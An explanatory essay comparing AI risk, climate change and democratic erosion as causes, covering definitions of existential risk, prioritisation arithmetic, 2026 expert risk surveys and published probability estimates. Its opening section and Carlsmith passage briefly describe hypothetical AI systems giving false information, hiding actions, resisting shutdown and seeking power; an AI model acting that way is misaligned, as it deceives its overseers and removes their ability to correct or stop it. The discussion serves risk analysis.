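# Ranking the transition to advanced AI against climate change and democratic erosion, and choosing which to work on

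## The three threats and what it means to rank them

Cause prioritisation means comparing large problems, called causes, to decide which should get money, research and careers first. Three causes that compete for the same donors, graduates and political attention are the transition to advanced AI, climate change (with the ecological loss it brings) and democratic erosion. They are awkward to compare because they differ a good deal in kind. Climate change is a physical process that scientists have measured for decades, democratic erosion is mostly something elected governments do to their own institutions, and much of the worry about AI concerns systems more capable than today's. A foundation with a fixed budget or a student choosing a career still compares them, even if only by picking one.

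### What people fear

The transition to advanced AI is the period in which AI systems match and then exceed people at most important work, and it includes the decisions people make about that change. The two main worries are loss of control and concentration of power. In a loss of control, AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer correct or stop them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how a system with the wrong goals might give false information, hide what it does or resist shutdown. It also reports that some experts find such scenarios implausible while others take human extinction seriously. In a concentration of power, a small group uses AI to gain lasting, unchecked power over everyone else. *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)*, a guide from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, argues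 that a dictator today needs the loyalty of a great many soldiers, but one person could control an army of machines. The transition that 80,000 Hours fears is short. In the fastest version it sketches, AI automates AI research, and about a year later hundreds of millions of smarter-than-human systems go to work across the economy. A slower version, driven by growing output of computer chips, takes 10 to 20 years.

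Climate change unfolds more slowly. People already suffer from the heat, floods and droughts that it worsens, the poorest most of all, and the damage grows with every fraction of a degree. In its October 2026 annual assessment of countries' plans against their climate targets, the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) projected warming of 2.8°C above pre-industrial levels by 2100 under current policies, according to the summary reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026) gives a figure of 2.6°C under countries' current commitments. Even on the most ambitious path that UNEP still thinks possible, warming would peak at about 1.7 to 1.8°C in the middle of the century before temperatures fell, as Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) explains. Some losses in the meantime may be irreversible, and UNEP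 names ice sheets, permafrost, ocean circulation and corals among those at risk. Ecological loss is the wider decline of species and of the forests, reefs, soils and fisheries on which people and other animals depend. Warming contributes to it, but so do land clearance, overfishing and pollution, which would continue even if the climate were stable.

Democratic erosion is the gradual weakening of fair elections, courts, a free press and other limits on rulers, usually by elected governments. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) uses the V-Dem dataset, in which thousands of scholars and country experts score how free each country is. It counts 44 countries moving towards autocracy at the end of 2025, up from 12 in 2005. It also puts 74% of humanity under autocracies, up from half in 2005, though a good part of that rise comes from India, which has more than a sixth of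 the world's people and which V-Dem no longer counts as a democracy. Averaged across countries, democracy has fallen back to its 1995 level, but weighting countries by population puts it back at its 1978 level. Erosion is already causing harm through censorship, the repression of civic groups and torture, the last of which grew substantially worse in 33 countries. The longer-term fear is of rulers whom nobody can ever remove. Still, erosion tends to take years, and it can reverse. Of the 18 countries becoming more democratic, ten were recovering from an earlier decline.

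### Permanent and recoverable catastrophes

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or an equally permanent loss of most of what humanity could have achieved. The second half of the definition is needed even though "existential" suggests only extinction. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, a philosophical survey of the possible definitions, finds that extinction alone fits badly. Humanity will die out eventually, if only when the universe runs down, so only *premature* extinction can count as the catastrophe. Some futures would also be about as bad with people still in them. Greaves lists three: a nuclear war or pandemic after which advanced civilisation never returns, a totalitarian regime that uses technology to hold the whole world permanently, and climate change so extreme that the Earth can support far fewer people from then on. Versions of all three threats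 can therefore qualify, so the definition alone does not rank AI first.

It does put great weight on the word "permanent", and permanence is hard to recognise. Greaves imagines a worldwide dictatorship that has just taken power with the help of AI. Someone living through the takeover could not be certain that it would last, or therefore that it was an existential catastrophe. Partly for this reason, she leans towards a definition based on what one could reasonably expect at the time, rather than on how things turn out. The difficulty is especially relevant to democratic erosion, because many regimes that looked immovable have fallen.

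Existential risk is the chance of an existential catastrophe, such as warming that permanently cuts the number of people the Earth can support. Our estimate of that chance can change because the danger itself changes or because we learn more about it. In *The Precipice Revisited*, an update to his 2020 book on existential risk, Ord observes that action on emissions has made the highest-emission futures less likely, which reduces the danger itself. Over the same years, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's scientific body on climate change, narrowed its likely range for how much the planet warms when carbon dioxide doubles from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. This also lowered the estimated risk, because extreme warming now looked less likely, although the planet had not become any less sensitive to carbon dioxide.

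A global catastrophe is worldwide harm from which recovery is possible. The reference entry *Existential catastrophe*, on a forum for people who compare causes, likewise treats a global but reversible collapse of civilisation as a global catastrophe rather than an existential one. Covid-19 is the obvious recent candidate. Ord calls it the biggest global disaster since the Second World War, with more than 25 million dead, but is clear that it was not an existential risk. Whether it counts as a global catastrophe depends on the death toll used as the threshold. Covid killed about 0.3% of humanity, so a threshold of 10% would exclude it. Two studies with different thresholds can therefore give very different probabilities of global catastrophe without any factual disagreement.

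How much worse a permanent catastrophe is than a recoverable one depends on whether we count future generations. 80,000 Hours compares a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, after which civilisation recovers, with one that kills everybody. If we count only people alive today, the second war is about 1% worse, but if we also count future generations, it is far worse because none of them would exist. This reasoning explains why some people spend their careers on dangers they think are unlikely.

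The usual definitions of existential risk refer to humanity, but Ord did not mean to exclude ecological loss that causes no human suffering. *Are existential risks just about humanity* includes a passage from his book in which he says that his focus on humanity should not exclude the value of the environment or of other animals. In practice, though, analysts of existential risk seldom count the death of a reef or the loss of a species as a harm in itself, so readers who value wild nature for its own sake can expect rankings based on existential risk to undercount it.

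A risk factor makes an existential catastrophe from another source more likely without being one itself. Racing between AI developers is a good example. A race need not hurt anybody directly, but companies that want to be first have a reason to cut corners on safety, as Ord warns, and that makes a loss of control more likely. Much of the case for treating climate change or democratic erosion as an existential concern is that they are risk factors too. Countries short of food or water may go to war with each other, and a government that no court or newspaper can check may handle AI recklessly. If these arguments hold, work on a threat that is very unlikely to end civilisation by itself may still lower the chance that something else does.

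### Four questions that sound like one

In 2013 Barack Obama called climate change "the global threat of our time". 80,000 Hours disagrees, arguing that even the worst scenarios of the UN's climate panel would leave most of the Earth habitable, and that climate work already attracts about $1.6 trillion a year. The two views may not contradict each other. Obama could have meant the harm that people suffer now, or the danger of a worldwide disaster. 80,000 Hours' first reason concerns permanent loss, and its second concerns how much difference the next dollar would make.

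Arguments about which threat "comes first" slide between these questions all the time, and it helps to pull them apart:

- Which threat does most harm now?
- Which is most likely to cause a global catastrophe?
- Which could do permanent damage?
- Where would one more person, or one more grant, help most?

The answers need not agree. Suppose an analyst had arrived at the following figures. They are pure invention and estimate nothing.

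| | Transition to advanced AI | Climate change | Democratic erosion | Resulting order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives lost or ruined this year | 1 million | 3 million | 5 million | Democracy, climate, AI |
| Chance this century of a global catastrophe (a tenth of humanity dies, the rest recover) | 4% | 6% | 3% | Climate, AI, democracy |
| Chance this century of an existential catastrophe | 2% | 0.1% | 0.5% | AI, democracy, climate |
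| Lives one more worker saves over a career, counting only people alive today | 25 | 10 | 40 | Democracy, AI, climate |

Each row puts the same three threats in a different order, and no row is a mistake. A relief agency planning next year's budget has good reason to focus on current harm. A government that stores grain and vaccines should care about recoverable catastrophes, because its stores could help people survive them. For somebody choosing a job, the figures on an extra worker are the most relevant. But those figures count only people alive today, which is a moral choice that is easy to miss. If the analyst also counted future generations, AI might move to the top of the last row, because it is the most likely of the three to destroy everything that would have come later.

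### Scale, neglectedness and tractability

One more worker might do the most good on a threat that is not the largest. In the invented example, a million people might already work on climate change, so a newcomer would mostly do work that others would have done anyway. AI and the defense of elections might both have few workers, but those working on AI might not agree on which work helps, while those defending elections might have a list of useful jobs that nobody has time to do.

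People who rank causes break this reasoning into three parts. Scale is how much good would come from solving a problem, or a given share of it. Neglectedness is how few people already work on it and how little money it already gets. Tractability, which 80,000 Hours calls "solvability", is how much of the problem a given proportional increase in resources would solve.

The word "proportional" matters there because the fields differ so much in size. 80,000 Hours estimates that about 1,000 people do research on keeping AI systems under control and true to human intentions, while millions work on climate change or global health. A 10% increase thus means 100 more people in the first field and at least 100,000 or so in the others. If a 10% increase did equal good in each, the average newcomer to the small field would do about a thousand times as much good as a newcomer to a field of a million.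 This is why neglectedness can outweigh large differences in scale when advocates multiply the three parts together. Neglectedness is also the easiest part of the method to abuse, since a field may be small because nobody has found anything useful to do in it. In that case a 10% increase achieves little, and the low tractability should cancel the advantage of being early. In any ranking, it is worth checking whether the analyst made that correction or only counted people.

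### Where the ranking of causes comes from

Governments and companies have long ranked dangers for practical reasons. A risk register lists hazards and scores each one on how likely it is over the next few years and how much damage it would do, so that a particular official or manager can prepare for it. Britain has published a national register since 2008. Such registers suit floods, power cuts and pandemics better than slow or unprecedented dangers, and their scores don't show where an extra worker would be most useful.

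The study of existential risk began with outcomes so bad that even a small chance of them might deserve attention. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in its present sense in a 2002 paper, and Ord's 2020 book brought the subject to a wider public. The worry about machines is older than the term, and Bengio and colleagues trace it to Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, who helped to found computing and related sciences.

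The habit of comparing whole causes came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find, by evidence and reasoning, where money and careers do the most good. It started with global health. 80,000 Hours grew out of figures that Ord showed to one of its founders, which ranked medical treatments by how much ill health each prevented per dollar. In those figures, the best treatments were about 10 times as cost-effective as the average one, 60 times as cost-effective as the median and 15,000 times as cost-effective as the worst. The original analysis contained mistakes that overstated the top result, but the top treatments stayed on top after correction. Since treatments could differ so much, the group reasoned that whole problems might too, and began comparing them. Its focus moved from global poverty in 2009 to factory farming, then to future generations and the catastrophes that could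 prevent them from existing, and by 2016 to AI.

The evidence got weaker at each step. Randomised trials supported the health figures, but nobody can run a trial on the end of civilisation. 80,000 Hours, which calls its guide "unabashedly opinionated", admits that progress against AI risk is much harder to measure than progress in global health. It still thinks work on AI risks could plausibly do another 100 times as much good as the best work in global health. It bases that figure on how few people do such work and how much would be lost in an existential catastrophe.

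## Reading the published rankings

Three surveys of experts published in 2026 differ on which global risks are most serious. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026*, published in January, ranks AI 30th of 33 risks over the next two years. The *Future Risks Report*, which the French insurer AXA published in October with the polling company Ipsos, ranks AI first, ahead of climate change. The United Nations' *Global Risk Report* ranks inaction on climate change first. The careers charity 80,000 Hours, which draws up its own list, puts AI first.

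Much of the experts' disagreement comes from how the rankings work, though some of the experts are probably guessing. A reader can trace the disagreement by checking who answered, what list they were given, how far ahead they looked and what they had to judge.

| | World Economic Forum | United Nations | AXA | 80,000 Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who judged | 1,302 leaders and experts | 1,300 stakeholders in 155 countries | 4,345 experts in 62 countries and regions | The charity's staff, with outside advice |
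| What they judged | Severity of 33 risks over two and ten years | Importance of 28 risks | Potential impact of 20 risks over five to ten years | Good that one more person could do |
| First place | Trade wars and sanctions (two years), extreme weather (ten years) | Climate change inaction | AI and big data | Risks from advanced AI |
| AI | 30th, then 5th | Concern up sharply | 1st, up from 4th | 1st |
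| Climate | Extreme weather 4th, then 1st | 1st | 2nd | Lowered in October 2024 |
| Nearest item to democratic erosion | Erosion of human rights and civic freedoms: 8th, then 16th | Power concentration through technology: concern up sharply | Social tensions 6th, social fragmentation 7th | AI-enabled power grabs, near the top |

### What the respondents had to judge

The World Economic Forum's respondents ranked AI 8th among risks for 2026, 30th for the two years to 2028 and 5th for the ten years to 2036. The 2026 ranking used a different method from the other two, so the drop to 30th doesn't mean respondents expected the danger to fade and then return. For 2026, according to the Forum's notes on method, each respondent picked the one risk most likely to cause a global crisis that year. AI got 4% of the picks, or about 50 people. For the longer periods, respondents scored every risk from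 1 to 7 for its "likely impact", and the Forum averaged the scores. A few dozen worried people can put a risk in the top ten when only first choices count, but when scores are averaged, low scores from people who aren't worried bring it down.

Few respondents also picked the lower-ranked items for 2026. "Geoeconomic confrontation", the Forum's name for sanctions, tariffs and similar measures, got 18%, and war got 14%, but every item from 11th place to 17th got about 2%, or some 26 people each. One of these was "critical change to Earth systems", which covers collapsing ice sheets and thawing permafrost. It fell from 7th to 13th in a year, but with so few people picking each item, a handful can move one several places.

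The World Economic Forum thinks AI ranked 30th over two years because respondents saw its dangers as still distant, or as part of other risks such as war and misinformation. If the second explanation is right, the low rank is a poor measure of how much people fear what AI can do. Somebody worried about machine-written propaganda could give a high score to misinformation, which came 2nd, and leave AI near the bottom. Over ten years AI ranks 5th, a rise of 25 places and the largest of any item. Both ranks are correct, so anyone who quotes one should also give the time horizon.

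"Likely impact" is awkward to score because it combines severity with probability. Suppose a respondent thinks AI has a 2% chance of killing everyone by 2036 and will otherwise do modest harm. She could give it a 7 for the severity of the worst case or a 2 because that case is unlikely. The scale also stops at 7, so a colleague who expects floods and heatwaves to kill hundreds of thousands of people can give extreme weather the same top score. An average of such scores cannot separate a recoverable catastrophe from a permanent one, and the case for putting existential risk first depends on that distinction. The Forum did not set out to make this distinction, and its definition of a global risk requires only harm to a "significant proportion" of the world's GDP, population or natural resources.

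The Forum came closer to asking about catastrophe in another question, where respondents rated the outlook on a five-step scale from "calm" (a negligible risk of global catastrophes) to "stormy" (global catastrophes looming). For the next ten years, 57% chose "stormy" or the step below it, "turbulent". When the Forum asked about each type of risk separately, close to three-quarters chose one of those two for the environment, the most pessimistic result of any category. Technology had the largest share expecting a calm or stable decade, at 18%. These answers cannot be compared with a forecast, because they contain no probabilities and the scale does not define how many deaths make a catastrophe.

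AXA's experts looked five to ten years ahead, so the Forum's ten-year ranking is the fair comparison. In the previous edition of AXA's *Future Risks Report* (2025), each respondent chose five risks from the list. A first choice earned five points, a second choice four, and so on down to one. A risk that 10% of respondents put first would score higher than one that 40% put fifth (0.5 points per respondent against 0.4). Strong feelings therefore count for more than they do in the Forum's averages.

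Because each respondent can choose only five risks, climate change can also fall in the ranking just because AI has become more pressing. AXA interpreted its 2025 results this way after climate change lost first place among its experts in Europe and Africa. The previous year had been the hottest on record, so the company thought that worry about other risks had grown, not that worry about the climate had shrunk. This explanation does not fit the Forum's two-year results, in which every environmental item fell in average score and most also fell in rank. Respondents rated near-term environmental harm as less severe than the previous year's respondents had.

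The UN's measure, importance, is the vaguest of the three. A risk can be important because it is likely, severe or urgent, or because someone is to blame for it. For an earlier edition, based on data from 2024, the United Nations asked which risks were most important and which ones multilateral institutions were least prepared for. In 2026 it also reported when respondents expected a risk to occur, and 36% expected a large-scale war within a year. Unlike a rating of importance, that is a forecast, which later events can prove right or wrong.

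Of all the survey questions, those about preparation come closest to measuring where extra work would help. In Ipsos' *AXA Future Risks Report 2026* (2026), only 9% of AXA's experts who chose AI as a top risk thought public authorities were well prepared for it, and 3% in Europe. The figure for climate change was 13%. There may be more for a newcomer to do about a danger that governments have neglected, but 9% and 13% are close, and neither figure shows whether the newcomer would achieve anything.

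### What was on the list

Respondents to the World Economic Forum's survey could not vote for climate change, because it was not among the 33 risks listed. The Forum classes it as a "structural force", a long-term shift that affects how fast and how far risks spread. Its effects appear under other names. In the ten-year ranking, extreme weather came first, biodiversity loss and ecosystem collapse second, critical change to Earth systems third, shortages of natural resources 6th and pollution 10th. Only AXA listed "climate change" itself. The UN's item was "climate change inaction", which is a failure of policy, so a respondent who expects moderate warming but thinks governments are responding very badly could still call it the most important risk.

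Dividing a threat into several items can raise or lower its apparent rank, depending on how the pollster counts. When respondents score every item separately, as they did for the Forum's two-year and ten-year rankings, dividing a threat doesn't lower its score and gives it more chances to rank highly. Environmental dangers filled half of the Forum's ten-year top ten partly because the environment had six items on the list. But when respondents pick only one item, dividing a threat splits its vote. For 2026, extreme weather got 8% of the picks, Earth systems 2% and biodiversity 1%. A single item for the environment might have come third with a clearer lead over polarisation and misinformation, which had 7% each.

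This affects democratic erosion most, because none of the three surveys has a separate item for it in the published results. The nearest item in the Forum's list is "erosion of human rights and/or of civic freedoms". Censorship and surveillance is a separate item, ranked 14th over two years and 15th over ten. Over the same periods, misinformation ranked 2nd and 4th, and societal polarisation 3rd and 9th. "State-based armed conflict" covers coups as well as wars and terrorism. A respondent whose main fear was an elected government dismantling the courts had to choose the closest of these items, and presumably not everyone chose the same one.

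Erosion of rights falls from 8th in the two-year ranking to 16th in the ten-year ranking because respondents expected other risks, including AI and ecological collapse, to worsen more. The drop does not show optimism about freedom, since according to the World Economic Forum, respondents expected only geoeconomic confrontation to become less severe between the two horizons.

AXA's list has even less on democracy. In 2026, experts ranked "social tensions and movements" 6th and "social fragmentation", a new item, 7th. Both describe how citizens get on with each other and with the authorities, and a ruler might quietly pack the electoral commission without causing either.

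The AI items need the same care. AXA's item combines "AI and big data", and in 2025 the people who chose it were mainly concerned about threats to human rights and interests. Those threats could include surveillance, biased loan decisions or theft of personal data, which are very different from a loss of control. The earlier edition of the United Nations' *UN Global Risk Report* has one item for AI and frontier technology and another for "technology-driven power concentration". The 2026 edition reports a sharp rise in concern about both kinds of danger, though its key findings don't quantify the rise. The power item is the only one in the three surveys that comes close to this overlap between AI and democracy. The Forum's similar-sounding item, "concentration of strategic resources and technologies", is about who controls access to minerals, materials and technologies and can dictate their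 price.

AXA also shortened its list from 25 risks to 20 between 2025 and 2026. The 2025 list had four technological items besides AI, including "risks related to smart and autonomous systems" and "ethical risks regarding the use of technology". If AXA removed or merged any of those, people who would have chosen them might have chosen AI instead, which could explain some of AI's rise from 4th to 1st. It is unlikely to explain all of it, since concern about AI also rose sharply in the UN's survey.

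### Who counted as an expert

The term "expert" covers very different people. The Forum drew its respondents from its own network. Of these, 38% came from business, 24% from academia, 13% from civil society, and 10% each from governments and international organisations. More than half lived in Europe or Northern America, and under 6% in sub-Saharan Africa. They were well-connected generalists who scored risks from across the whole list, and their scores counted equally whatever their field.

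The UN surveyed about the same number of people across 155 countries, or roughly eight per country. Respondents to the earlier edition came from government, business, civil society and academia. That breadth is useful for a question about importance, since people in the countries that warming hits hardest should have a say in the answer. It does not make the respondents better informed about how dangerous any particular risk is.

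AXA's panel is the strangest of the three. Of the 3,595 experts in its 2025 survey, 82% worked for AXA, and the company says it included all staff "rather than only those with expertise in specific areas". The rest came from its professional networks, mainly in financial services. According to the technical notes in AXA's *Future Risks Report 2025* (2025), the company sent out the survey link itself, and the outsiders were mainly clients and brokers. If the 2026 panel is similar, the headline that experts now fear AI more than climate change mostly reflects opinion inside one insurance company. Insurers know a lot about floods and cyberattacks because they pay claims for them, but there is less reason to think that AXA's employees know how AI systems will behave in 2035.

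Rankings also differ by region. In 2025 AXA's African experts put cybersecurity first, AI second and climate change third, while its European experts put geopolitical instability first and AI fifth. Only 128 respondents were in Africa, compared with 1,720 in Europe, so the African ranking is weak evidence. Still, the difference shows how a worldwide average can hide disagreement between regions, particularly when one region supplies nearly half of the answers.

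The Forum ran a second survey that shows how much a ranking can depend on the respondents and the question. Between March and June 2025, it asked more than 11,000 business leaders in 116 economies to name the five biggest threats to their own country over the next two years. Economic downturn came first in Australia, Brazil, Canada and Belgium, and inflation came first in Algeria and Cameroon. AI came fifth in Belgium. It is unsurprising that executives worry about recessions when asked about their own country's next two years, and it would be silly to quote them as evidence that recessions are more dangerous than ecological collapse.

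AXA and Ipsos also polled 24,000 members of the public in 19 countries in 2026. Climate change came first in every age group, and AI rose from 7th to 2nd. Because the poll used representative samples, unlike the expert panel, it is stronger evidence of the direction in which opinion is changing, but it does not show that the public is right about the danger.

### When they answered

The Forum published its results in January 2026, but its respondents had answered between 12 August and 22 September 2025. Those answers were more than a year old when AXA's new results appeared in October 2026. A year makes a lot of difference for AI, though little for floods or pollution.

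AXA's previous survey allows a better comparison, because its fieldwork ran in May and June 2025, only a couple of months before the Forum's. AXA's experts put climate change first and AI 4th over five to ten years, while the Forum's put extreme weather first and AI 5th over ten years. The panels and their lists of risks were different, but the rankings were nearly the same. So the gap between AI in 30th place and AI in first comes mostly from the difference in time horizon, and much of the rest looks like a real change of opinion between 2025 and 2026.

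A change in the rankings doesn't necessarily mean that the danger has changed, as the case of pandemics suggests. AXA's experts ranked pandemics and infectious diseases first in 2020, but by 2025 they had dropped out of the experts' top ten. In the UN's 2026 survey, biological risks and new pandemics fell further in perceived importance than any other risk, and the Forum's respondents ranked infectious diseases 27th over a two-year horizon. Nothing suggests that the chance of another pandemic fell so steeply. People worry about what has just happened or is in the news, and experts seem to do so too. AI was in the news in 2026, but it had also become much more capable, so some of the extra concern was probably justified, though we can't tell from a ranking how much.

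### What the publishers want

Each publisher has something to gain from the subject. AXA sells insurance against several of the risks on its list, and its 2025 report says that 89% of the experts surveyed, most of whom were AXA employees, think insurers have an important role in protecting people from future risks. The UN reports that respondents see joint action between governments, which the UN exists to organise, as the most effective response to global risks. The World Economic Forum brings governments and companies together, and its report's preface calls cooperation "indispensable". Marsh, an insurance broker, and Zurich Insurance were partners on previous editions, and the Forum thanks a group of chief risk officers from companies such as Danske Bank and the energy company Vattenfall for their help with the latest one.

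None of this means that anybody altered the results. One insurer announced that its experts had stopped ranking climate change first, which it would probably not have done if it wanted to frighten customers about floods. The publishers' interests are easier to see in their choice of questions. An insurer asks whether insurance helps, and an organization set up to promote cooperation asks about cooperation. None of them had much reason to ask what a graduate should work on for the next forty years.

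### A list for people choosing what to work on

80,000 Hours ranks problems by marginal impact, the difference that one more person or one more unit of money would make. *Updates to our problem rankings of factory farming, climate change, and more* (2024) calls the words "on the margin" crucial, because the charity takes as given how the rest of society spends its resources. The charity also judges impact "impartially and in expectation". This means that it does not favour people for being near or familiar, and that it weighs each possible result by its probability, so a small chance of preventing an enormous loss can outweigh a near-certain modest benefit.

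80,000 Hours lowered climate change on its list in that October 2024 update. The Forum's respondents marked down environmental dangers a year later, but theirs was a different finding. They judged that environmental harm over two years would be less severe. 80,000 Hours was judging where a newcomer could do most, and a problem can fall on that kind of list without becoming less harmful, because others are already working on it or a better opportunity has turned up. The charity says it thinks every problem on its list is very important.

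Behind the order is the multiplication of scale, tractability and neglectedness. Early versions used a qualitative score for tractability. 80,000 Hours later replaced the score with a quantity: the percentage of the problem that it expects a doubling of resources to solve. Where progress is easy, it suggested, a doubling might remove 10 to 100% of the damage, and where progress is slow perhaps 1%. With that definition, and treating each newcomer as an equal share of the doubling, the calculation can be written out:

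good done by one more person = *G* × *s* / *N*

Here *G* is the good done by solving 1% of the problem, *s* is the percentage that a doubling would solve, and *N* is the number of people already at work. One more person is 1/*N* of a doubling. In an invented example, two problems have equal scale. The first has 1,000 people working on it and progress is slow, so *s* is 1. The second has a million people working on it and is easier, so *s* is 50. A newcomer solves 0.001% of the first problem or 0.00005% of the second, and so does 20 times as much good in the smaller field, even though progress there is much harder.

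This result is fragile, however. If doubling the work in the small field would solve only 0.01% of the problem, a newcomer there would do a fifth as much good as one in the large field, and the ranking would reverse. People who study climate policy can look at what earlier spending on solar panels or insulation achieved. Nobody has seen a doubling of work on AI risk prevent a catastrophe, so for AI the most important number in the formula is largely a matter of judgement.

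The charity once published much more of this arithmetic. According to *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*, a reference entry from Effective Altruism Concepts, the charity's 2016 analysis found work on AI risk over a thousand times more promising than work on health in developing countries, the lowest-rated area. Readers could take a quiz, adjust the assumptions and see how the results changed. The charity's strongest recommendations also included research into which causes to prioritise and the promotion of effective altruism.

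In June 2025, the charity 80,000 Hours removed "meta" problems, those whose solution helps with other problems, from its list for simplicity and clarity (*Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems*, 2025). It also added AI-enabled power grabs near the top, along with other problems that might follow if AI soon matched people across most kinds of work. This was a significant change for anyone comparing AI with democratic erosion, because part of the threat to democracy now ranked near the top as a branch of the AI problem. Defending courts or elections against politicians who use ordinary methods is a different problem, and the high ranking of power grabs does not automatically apply to it.

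80,000 Hours currently ranks the risks of advanced AI highest, naming loss of control and the use of AI by dictators and others to concentrate power. It gives several reasons besides the size of the danger. AI is advancing so quickly that waiting for certainty could mean acting too late. 80,000 Hours counts fewer than 10,000 people worldwide working on reducing the risks. AI may also affect every other problem on the list, so even somebody who would rather work on factory farming should think about how AI could help or hurt there. A climate or democracy specialist could therefore follow the advice without changing fields.

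Supporters can also point out that the charity recommended work on preventing pandemics long before Covid-19 and on AI risk long before ChatGPT, as Benjamin Todd, one of its founders, notes in *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*. This is decent evidence that the method can find serious problems before they become fashionable, which the expert surveys have not been good at. But it isn't evidence that the people who followed the advice did more good than they would have done elsewhere, which is what the list is meant to predict.

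Some readers object that they cannot check the ranking. *Should 80,000 Hours be more transparent about how they rank*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises this objection and quotes the charity's account of how it works. Colleagues review every article, and outside researchers comment on drafts of major research. The charity also regularly surveys specialists and general advisers about its central views. For the list of problems, one person gathers opinions from inside and outside the organisation and decides the official position.

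This only partly answers the complaint. It explains who decides and describes more checking than many rankings get but, unlike the 2016 version, it gives no scores or weights that outsiders could recalculate. The charity calls the list its "best guess" in the text that Small Wars Journal reprinted in January as *What Are the Most Pressing World Problems?* (2026). That modesty has some merit, because a precise score based on a guess about *s* would look more reliable than it is. A range would have been better than either a single score or none, because it would show whether climate change ranks just below AI or far below it.

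The charity also surveys advisers, whom it describes as people "who share our values". Consulting them is a sensible way to apply a particular set of values well, but readers with different values cannot tell from the advisers' agreement whether AI should still come first.

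## Estimating the chance of the worst outcomes

A threat's place on a list doesn't show how likely it is to end in disaster. Weighing a small chance of extinction against a near-certain harm requires a probability. Estimates from several people and groups of the chance that AI causes extinction range from one in three to one in 30 million. They differ partly because people disagree about AI and partly because of how people produce such numbers.

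### Numbers for events that have never happened

A weather forecaster might give a 20% chance of rain on hundreds of days over a few years, and we can check whether it rained on about a fifth of them. Human extinction has no such record and never will, because nobody would be left to keep it. A probability of extinction is therefore a degree of belief. Someone who puts it at 1% thinks it about as likely as drawing the only red ball from a bag of a hundred. Two careful people can look at the same evidence and hold very different degrees of belief.

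The simplest way to estimate the chance is to have one well-read person weigh the evidence and give a number. A group is usually more reliable, because individual mistakes can cancel out and taking the median (the middle answer) limits the effect of one extreme estimate. But mistakes cancel out only if people make different ones, and people who have all read the same book may share its errors.

Analysts can also break the event into steps, estimate each one and multiply. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith did this for AI in 2021, and Hadshar lists his steps in a post written with the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how to make predictions more accurate. Carlsmith gave 65% to the claim that by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan and act with advanced skill. He gave 80% to people having strong incentives to build and use them. He put 40%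 on it being much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to use. Finally, he gave 65% to some of those systems then seeking power with very damaging results, such as a trillion dollars of harm. Each figure assumes that the earlier steps have happened, so the chance of all four is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 ≈ 0.14

or about 14%. Carlsmith's figure for an existential catastrophe was lower, at 5%, because a very damaging failure need not be a permanent one.

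A critic can dispute one step of such an estimate and see how much the answer changes, which is hard to do with a single overall guess. The answer can change a lot, though. Adding ten percentage points to each of Carlsmith's four steps raises the result from 14% to 25%. The number of steps matters too, since someone who gives each of ten steps an 80% chance ends up at 11%, even though she thinks each step is likely. A disaster might also come by a route that isn't in the chain.

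### Ord's one in six

The best-known estimates are Ord's personal judgments, published in his 2020 book, *The Precipice*. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the following hundred years at 1 in 10 from AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, 1 in 1,000 each from nuclear war and climate change, and 1 in 6 from all sources combined. These estimates are no longer current, and Ord has since said that the risk from climate change has fallen.

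Ord offered his estimates as orders of magnitude, any of which could easily be three times too high or too low. He gave numbers because readers interpret phrases like "a small risk" in very different ways. The estimates allow for people recognizing the dangers and responding, rather than carrying on as before. Even if his AI figure were three times too high and his climate figure three times too low, the risk from AI would still be about 11 times the risk from climate change.

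That margin of error is the weakest part of the table. Ord explains his reasoning in words but gives no calculation that others could rerun. Other people's estimates of the same risk differ from his by far more than a factor of three. James Fodor, who wrote a critical review of the book, put the risk from AI at 0.0005%, according to the estimates that Hadshar collected. Ord's figure is 20,000 times as high. His total of one in six has the same problem, because AI makes up most of it. His estimates for the other risks come to about 7%.

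Another problem is that Ord, a philosopher, estimated risks from nuclear war, pandemics, climate and AI, and no one person can know the research on all four equally well. In an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, an economist who has run forecasting studies, said he thought Ord's book was a good survey but was uneasy that so many people relied on the forecasts of one person with limited knowledge of each field. Covid-19 had just made people think about catastrophes, and Karger and the psychologist Philip Tetlock could find no systematic attempt to ask a large group about all the main risks together, so they decided to do it themselves.

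### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 89 superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate short-term predictions, and 80 experts on particular risks. (Some summaries swap the two numbers.) All participants answered the questions about catastrophe and extinction, plus a random selection from 45 shorter-term questions on subjects such as AI progress and clean energy.

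Participants made their forecasts in four stages. They first forecast independently, then revised their forecasts in teams made up of only experts or only superforecasters. Next, the organisers merged these into mixed teams, which argued and revised again. In the last stage, each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could update once more. Participants also had to explain their reasoning, and by the end they had written more than five million words.

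It is difficult to reward forecasters for accuracy when the outcome won't be known until 2100, or when the outcome is human extinction and nobody would be left to reward. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had already argued that ordinary forecasting tournaments suit this subject badly because feedback comes so slowly. For dates after 2030, the organisers therefore used "reciprocal scoring", in which each participant predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and those who came closest scored best. The hope is that people who accurately predict the views of a well-informed group are also good judges of the evidence. The organisers also awarded cash prizes for the arguments that teammates voted most useful.

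A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, probably nothing in recorded history would meet that definition, since the Black Death and the Mongol conquests each killed perhaps a fifth of humanity but took decades. Extinction meant fewer than 5,000 people left alive, a threshold even harder to reach because people on remote islands or in bunkers might survive most disasters.

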